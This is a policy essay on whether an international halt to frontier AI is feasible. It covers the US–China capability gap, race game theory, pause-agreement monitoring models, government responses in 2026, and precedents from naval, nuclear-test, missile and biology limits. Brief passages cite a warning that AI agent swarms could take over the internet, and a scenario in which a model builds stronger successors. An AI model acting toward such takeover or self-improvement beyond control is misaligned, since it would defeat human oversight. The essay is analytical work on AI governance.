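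Some of these estimates are closer than they look. A percentage gap depends on where the scale begins. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points is only about 5% of a leading model's score, yet OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Timing also matters, because a new Chinese model looks best just before the next American release. A model can also be close on one kind of task and far behind on another. CAISI (2026), working with UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

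Six to nine months seems the best estimate of American companies' lead in late 2026. It is based only on models that the public can use, so it leaves out any further lead from models the companies haven't released.

For a halt, how far the followers lag may matter less than what they would do after catching up. If they mostly copy, they might stall at about the level where the leaders halted. In September three US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, but several of China's leading labs deny it. Epoch AI looked for signs of copying in company accounts, reasoning that a company that learns from the leaders needs fewer experiments and can put more of its research compute into final training runs. The accounts of the Chinese developer MiniMax fit this pattern but Z.ai's do not, so it remains unclear whether the followers mostly copy.

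Even followers that can develop new methods themselves would need enough chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, not counting chips it rents abroad. These are divided among dozens of companies, but a state project that pooled them would have had roughly as many as OpenAI was using then.

### Counting the actors

Gul counts three companies competing at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI have enough chips to join them, and in September both had models ranked above Kimi K3. Other companies are further behind but could probably reach today's frontier within a year or two. Gul says dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, but some are specialists, and others would presumably drop out as costs rise.

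| What they could do | What they need | Who, in late 2026 | Rough number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the frontier | About a million H100-equivalents and tens of billions of dollars a year | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; perhaps Meta and SpaceXAI | 3 to 5 |
| Match today's frontier within a year or two | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips and perhaps 200 skilled people | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi, Meituan; Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia; Mistral in France | 15 to 30 |
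| Run or adapt a released model | Anything from a home computer to an eight-chip server | Companies, universities, governments, criminals and hobbyists almost everywhere | Too many to count |

The number in the middle row is a judgement, and a stricter standard for matching the frontier might halve it. Nearly all the companies in the first two rows are American or Chinese, so those two governments could stop most of them, but no government could stop the actors in the third row.

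Premise 2 is therefore right about who can follow, though not about who can lead at any given moment. Training that only a few can afford today becomes affordable to many. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, and better methods and data cut the compute needed to a third each year. Training an equally capable model would then cost about $1 million after four years. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, the price would reach that level in little more than two years, and at Patel and Han's slower rate in about seven. A halt that begins with three to five companies would have to cover more and more other actors as the price fell. Physics sets a minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a similar minimum for training a dangerous model.

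## Why do companies and states press on when they see the danger?

No one with enough chips to advance AI has to use them, yet some of the people who warn most loudly about AI run the companies that build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026). He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. He argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would forgo the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Premise 3 extends this dilemma to everyone who could take the next step.

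### One skill, two uses

In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for security flaws in the Firefox web browser. The model found 22 in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write attacks that exploited the flaws, but it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. For a while, AI could help defenders find flaws but was much less able to exploit them. But later that year, in the American and British government tests on Chrome, the best American models took control about half the time. The tests were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

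Defensive and offensive uses of AI in cybersecurity are hard to separate because they share most of their steps. To find a flaw, a model reads the program, works out which inputs the programmer failed to foresee, and tries them until something breaks. An engineer needs the input that breaks the program to fix it, and an attacker needs it to begin an attack. Engineers often want a working attack too, because it shows which of several hundred bugs to fix first. Even the repair helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

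The difference between a defender and a thief is mostly who owns the computer, which a model often cannot determine. A law can punish the thief, and a company can choose its customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, off general sale and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. These measures restrict only how models are used, whereas a ban on building any model that can attack software would also ban the best tools for repairing it. Some other dangers are easier to isolate. For example, a developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without most customers noticing.

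Defenders also have reason to want the next model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maker fixes 95. An attacker who independently finds ten of the original 100 has about a 40% chance of having at least one that remains unfixed. A better model might find the last five, and the program's maker will want it even more if attackers are about to get a similar one.

### Twenty small risks

If the path to superintelligence had twenty steps, each with a clear gain, such as a better medical assistant, and a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). But people would only have to approve a 1% risk at a time. At the twentieth step, the first nineteen risks would be in the past, and the trade-off would look as good as it did at the start. Quinn's self-torturer sees each step the same way.

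Whoever takes a step in AI development gets most of the gain, while the risk falls on everyone. Suppose a step earns a company $20 billion but carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The world's expected loss is $100 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion and the step looks very profitable. If five companies each took twenty such steps and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63%.

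These totals assume that the risks are independent. The total risk might be as low as 1% if the outcome of every step depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether today's training methods can produce trustworthy systems at all. A good safety record does little to show which assumption is right. Ten steps that each carry a 1% risk will all go safely about 90% of the time, so a company that has taken ten safely has learnt very little about the risk of the eleventh.

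Halting development has its own risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using existing models. The danger from use accumulates, so a risk of 1% a month would reach about 11% in a year. A halt removes the danger from training but not the danger from use, which falls only as people learn to make the existing models safer.

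### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Two rivals who both see the danger may still race, depending on what each expects to win or lose. Gan's paper gives illustrative numbers for two countries. Each values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. They share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country can therefore expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, but 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances alone. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

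| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). B reasons the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, though each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

If both governments believe that one country advancing alone is as dangerous as both advancing, with a 40% chance of catastrophe either way, the same formulas give a different game. Gan doesn't consider this case.

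| Stag hunt | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **A advances** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Here country A should pause if country B will pause and advance if B will advance, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. With these payoffs, a country does better to pause if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will pause too.

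The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt only when both governments believe the risk from a lone advance is above 34%. A government that puts the risk at 20% will advance regardless, and a rival that knows this will advance too, however high it thinks the risk is. The two games also need different kinds of agreement. Good evidence that the other side is pausing may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it makes cheating more tempting unless cheating has consequences.

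### More rivals and more information

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

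A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters much more than risk-taking for winning the race. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given the others' choices.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. The paper has longer formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

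| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. If nobody knows who is ahead, each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. If everyone knows, the runner-up is likely to be closer behind, which gives the leader more reason to cut safety. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

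Information about rivals' progress raises the risk because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Developers now publish benchmark scores whenever they release a model, which puts them close to the model's fully informed case. The effect of information also complicates a halt, since inspectors who check compliance may reveal who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity between teams. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67% to 45%.

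The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single finish line, which fits poorly with gradual progress, and its teams can't stop or sign an agreement. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although customers may well prefer an AI system that does what they ask. The effect of a close rival is easier to believe, since OpenAI's 2025 safety framework explicitly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a risky system first.

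### An agreement with a clock

Gan mainly asks how long two countries could keep up an agreement to pause. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than the length of its lead. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

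Both countries then agree to a 36-month pause and pay for monitoring. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them secretly resumes development. If the other finds out in time, it restarts too, and the cheat gets only the race payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Let w be the number of months in which the other country can still respond, and m the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a breakout. Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

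m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

The response time w is twelve months at the start, which is long enough to make the agreement worthwhile. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out in month 24 has sixteen times the computing power it had on the first day, while the leader's model has stayed the same, so the follower catches up in 5.7 months instead of twelve. After 18.9 months of the pause, the response time drops below 6.9 months, and from then on the burden of the monitoring needed would outweigh the benefits of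 cooperation.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

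Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, so each country gains more from the agreement and less from breaking it. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit comes from the pause itself, because after month 31.8 too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

Gan proves that, regardless of the calibration, the response time shrinks whenever the follower does some research of its own and its computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would prevent this shrinking. But every date in the table depends on chosen inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is only illustrative. The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calculated the strength of diffusion from them.

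The dates depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. With an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival. With a 28% chance, cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts about three days. Deterrence also gives limited protection. At the start of the main example, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average, but few governments would feel safe relying on it.

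### How governments answered in September 2026

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. He proposed first giving outside evaluators access to each company, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally holding talks with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

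President Trump rejected it the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep its lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but said that AI would do far more good than harm. A day later he called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But his White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that Amodei's safeguards could be a model for the industry, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

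Beijing objected to the terms. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

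Trump described a large prize and a small danger, and those beliefs produce a prisoner's dilemma. China's complaint is harder to dismiss. A slowdown that keeps the best chips from the follower would require it to accept second place, so the offer may look to Beijing closer to the payoff of 0.6 than to 2.5. Neither government had much reason to think the other was about to pause.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". They agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. Afterwards Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish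 AI safety channel* (2026). He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates. Within days, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China were setting up the hotline and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this. Trump, meanwhile, said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

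None of this limits what either country may build. The hotline could still help a little, because a government that hears promptly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. That government may also learn something about how dangerous the technology is, and a stag hunt depends on both sides believing that the technology is dangerous.

### Holding back, and racing by choice

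Companies and states don't always race as much as the models predict. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held back its release, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market, so Anthropic's restraint was expensive and gave the world a few extra months at most. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own training twice, and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. States have also sometimes given up useful weapons.

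People in experiments also cooperate more than the simple theory predicts. A 1995 review by David Sally covered more than a hundred prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that people cooperated nearly half the time, and more often when they could talk first. Those players had little at stake, and none answered to shareholders or voters. But AI developers do talk, and they face the choice repeatedly. Gradual progress may help them cooperate, because each side can hold back a little, see whether the other does the same, and resume if it doesn't. This is harder when a single breakthrough could decide the race.

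The leading country may also have more room to slow down than it admits. In Gan's simulations, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for that long, it falls only slightly further, to 27%. These results assume that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side. Without that assumption, the leader's pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. In either case, the pause uses up the entire lead. Still, Trump treats the American lead as a reason not to slow down, even though it would let the United States slow down without falling behind.

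Some critics think the competitors largely created the AI race themselves. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies frightened by their own models to slow down and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and pointed out that they could face enormous liability if their products caused a serious cyberattack. Sacks opposes regulation, but companies do choose how fast to go, and fear of rivals has led people to start new companies. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 several of its staff, worried about safety, left to start Anthropic. The founders of both companies wanted to bring more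 caution to frontier AI development, but they also added to the competition.

The belief that winning is nearly everything also helps drive the race. In Gan's example, governments value strategic control four times as much as survival without it. If both valued it less than twice as much, the same formulas would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did, even if the risks stayed the same. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" therefore has more reason to race, and saying so helps cause the race, because a rival who hears it has to expect that government to advance.

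If one company took Sacks's advice, the others would still be racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the settings used above and full information, the chance of disaster falls only from 67% to 61% when one of five teams drops out. It might not fall at all if the team that left had been the most careful of the five.

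## Have limits on other useful technologies held?

Governments have often agreed to arbitrary limits on continuous quantities, and scientists have sometimes put off research they wanted to do. The three arms treaties below are mainly relevant to premise 1, since each limited something that comes in degrees, whether a ship's weight, the force of an explosion or the range of a missile. The biological cases are more relevant to premises 2 and 3, because much of the work needs only ordinary laboratory equipment and the same methods can be used for both medicine and weapons.

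### Battleships by the ton

By 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning fleets of battleships that they could barely afford. The British Admiralty lacked the money for the race but couldn't risk stopping if the others went on, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931).

In February 1922 these three countries, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), as its text is titled, limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and most other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships in total, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the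 United States gave up 771,000 tons of ships, including unfinished ones.

The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty were chosen for convenience. Britain suggested 10,000 tons for cruisers because it wanted to keep a class it was already building, and the figure also suited American and Japanese plans. The treaty had no inspectors and relied on the signatories to report the size of each new ship to one another. Building a battleship in secret would have been difficult, because it takes years and requires a shipyard that is hard to hide.

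Designers found ways round nearly every numerical limit. Tonnage is complicated to measure (Naval Gazing, 2018), and the treaty's definition left out fuel and spare water for the boilers. Britain therefore protected two new battleships against torpedoes with spare water, whose weight didn't count. Japan designed an aircraft carrier of less than 10,000 tons because carriers that small fell outside its quota. It also rebuilt its old battleships, which the treaty allowed if the work was for defence against aircraft and submarines and added no more than 3,000 tons (Osprey Publishing, *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*). To comply with a later treaty, Japan gave some cruisers 6.1-inch guns, then replaced them with 8-inch guns after leaving that treaty. Italy built cruisers of over 11,000 tons and misreported their weight.

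The limits also changed what navies wanted. Before 1922 most of them were building light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Afterwards, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, every navy needed 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, although European navies had learnt nothing in the First World War that justified them. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) suggests that the treaty's unused allowance for carriers helped make carriers so important in naval war. One of the converted ships, the *Akagi*, was the flagship of the force that attacked Pearl Harbor.

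*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided to make. Since 1919 Britain had budgeted on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, was looking for a chance to scrap a building plan Japan could not complete. Costlow is probably right that the treaty came at a convenient moment. But a government that wants to stop may still need to know that its rivals will stop too, which was the Admiralty's difficulty.

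The battleship limits mostly held for about 14 years, but they were vulnerable because they ranked Japan's navy below America's. Katō thought that three-fifths of the American tonnage was better than losing an unrestricted race, but many of his officers found it humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later. An AI agreement that kept China permanently behind the United States might cause similar resentment.

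### Explosions by the kiloton

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a graded quota, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller tests. The diplomats set this proposal aside, partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than the Soviet government would accept.

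Accounts differ on how the leaders filled the blank. An American official told Soviet diplomats that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, got the figure down to 200 and then 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that President Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons and that Kissinger raised it to 150 when the defence secretary insisted. In both accounts the number came from haggling, as premise 1 would predict, and the two sides still reached an agreement.

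The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976, and the United States used the delay to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit. It assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. An AI threshold with a future start date would give developers a similar reason to hurry.

The treaty also faced a dual-use problem, because a nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon. The Soviet Union set off 124 nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as making underground stores for gas. The two countries needed a second treaty to prevent either side from passing off weapons tests as engineering. That treaty took a year and a half to negotiate and allowed foreign observers to attend the largest blasts.

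Measuring the explosions was harder still. Seismologists estimate a distant explosion's yield from how much it shakes the ground, using a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

A and B are constants that American scientists had worked out from past explosions, mainly in Nevada. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the shaking, so the same bomb produces a larger signal almost anywhere else. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. Applying only half the necessary correction would still have given about 155 kilotons, just over the later limit.

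American monitors made a similar mistake with Soviet tests. In 1977 their scientific panel chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to miss a violation. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated charges between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty.

Even with the right correction, readings were uncertain by a factor of two. If a country tested at exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of readings would fall between 75 and 300, and half would appear to show a violation. Cheating was also risky, because a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less. A 200-kiloton test would do so about a fifth of the time, but three in a row would all do so only about 1% of the time. Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining independent measurements. With n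 methods that each have an uncertainty factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

President Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a method that estimates a blast's yield from how fast it crushes a cable buried about ten metres away. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* supported his complaint that remote seismology was too inaccurate. Van der Vink and Paine reply that well-calibrated seismic stations would have done about as well, and that some officials prolonged the dispute to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but a 1988 experiment gave the pair's argument some support. CORRTEX put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while the Soviet news agency reported a seismic reading of 140.

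The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better monitoring. By then they had carried out about 500 underground tests while saying they were observing the limit. Several reviews had found no technical basis for the charges of Soviet cheating. The limit also became easier to keep as missiles grew more accurate, because a more accurate missile can destroy its target with a smaller warhead.

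### Missiles by the kilometre

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored factory gates. A ban on a whole class of missiles is easier to check than a quota, because inspectors can prove a violation by finding one missile, without counting the rest.

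The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* recounts that the United States accused Russia of violations from at least 2013, and that Russia made accusations of its own. The main dispute was over a cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said its range was under 500 kilometres, which is hard for outsiders to disprove because a missile can be tested at less than its full range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, partly because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned kind. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* reports that, according to Ukrainian prosecutors, a 9M729 flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025.

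Both sides had also kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. In 2012 Russia tested a missile called the RS-26 to about 5,800 kilometres, slightly beyond the upper limit of the banned range. American officials say that the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia has since fired at Ukraine, is based on it. Anthropic has nevertheless cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026).

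### Pauses and bans in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were to hold off on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

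The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the closest precedent for pausing research until there are safety rules, but it had advantages that an AI pause would lack. It was short and covered a narrow set of experiments. Few laboratories could do them, and most relied on public money. There was also hardly any industry to protect, since Genentech, which later used the technique to make human insulin, did not yet exist. Compliance with the rules that followed weakened once a commercial product was in sight. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were competing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

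Bans on cloning people have lasted longer. Dozens of countries adopted them after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Aguirre cites past limits on bioengineering humans as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. But few people want a clone, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so there was little temptation to break the bans.

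Editing an embryo's genes is easier and more appealing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Official guidelines forbade this, but he managed it with a small team, cheap tools and the help of a fertility clinic. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned him, and the practice did not spread in the years that followed.

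The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, and growing anthrax in a tank may be legal for vaccine research but not for a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learnt the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Bill Joy had hoped to base the verification of relinquishment on the regime for biological weapons, but talks on giving it inspectors collapsed in 2001, the year after his article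 appeared.

### Technologies that nobody built

States and companies have also dropped many technologies without a treaty. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, 2022) describes a wide range of cases, and Maas has since listed about 160 candidates. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's, but it was never built. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The list even includes AI, because in the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

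Maas warns that such cases are easy to miss, so restraint may be more common than it looks. People forget the weapons that nobody built, and when a state abandons a project, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked.

A list of abandoned technologies is a good reason to distrust claims that a technology is inevitable, but it cannot show how often restraint works without a matching list of failures. Some of the cases also have more ordinary explanations. Maas says that early electric cars lost ground partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but weak batteries must also have mattered. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of Maas's essay with added caveats, says that many cases need further study and that the record does not show that restraint on AI is wise. Maas also finds that states gave up technologies more readily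 when development was long and offered nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions are weaker or absent in AI.

### How AI compares

| Case | Visible equipment | Actors | Commercial value | Clarity of the line | What one violation can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Shipyards and ships | 5 states | Almost none | Exact, with loopholes | Slightly strengthen one navy |
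| Large nuclear tests | Shaking detectable worldwide | 2 states | Small | Exact, but hard to measure | Help perfect one warhead |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Factories and bases, but mobile launchers | 2 states | None | Exact, but range is easy to dispute | Threaten nearby cities |
| Recombinant DNA | Ordinary laboratories | Dozens of laboratories at first | Large, but mostly later | A list of experiments | Perhaps start an outbreak |
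| Cloned or edited babies | Fertility clinics | Many clinics | Modest | Clear | Harm a few children |
| Biological weapons | Much the same as for vaccines | Most states | Large for the shared methods | Depends on purpose | Perhaps start an epidemic |
| Frontier AI | Very large data centres | 3 to 5 leaders, 15 to 30 close followers | Enormous | Exact for compute, vague for ability | Unknown, perhaps catastrophic |

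An arbitrary numerical limit can work when the parties can measure the quantity it restricts. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs is no more arbitrary than the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. Inspectors with access to a data centre could measure the compute used in a training run far more accurately than seismologists could measure the yield of a Soviet bomb, since two estimates of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 differed by only about 16%.

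Such limits also encourage evasion just below the line. Distillation exploits a counting rule, much as Britain did with its boiler water, and training an old model further resembles rebuilding an old battleship. But evasion can gain more in AI. If naval engineering had improved as fast as AI training, by a factor of three a year, a 35,000-ton battleship from 1925 would have matched a 945,000-ton one from 1922.

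AI's commercial value looks like the biggest obstacle to limiting it. None of the three arms treaties took a profitable product away from anyone, and even peaceful nuclear explosions, which promised only modest benefits, required a separate treaty. The number of actors is less of a problem. Few developers can build frontier AI, much as few countries could build battleships, while many more can work in biology. This is true at least while other AI developers remain behind the leaders.

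The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic readings that could be off by a factor of two because they thought that one undetected test would gain the Soviet Union little and that they would detect repeated cheating. An AI agreement could use the same standard if danger grows gradually. But if a single secret training run could produce a model able to build much stronger successors, inspectors would have to catch the first violation.

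## What would an international halt require?

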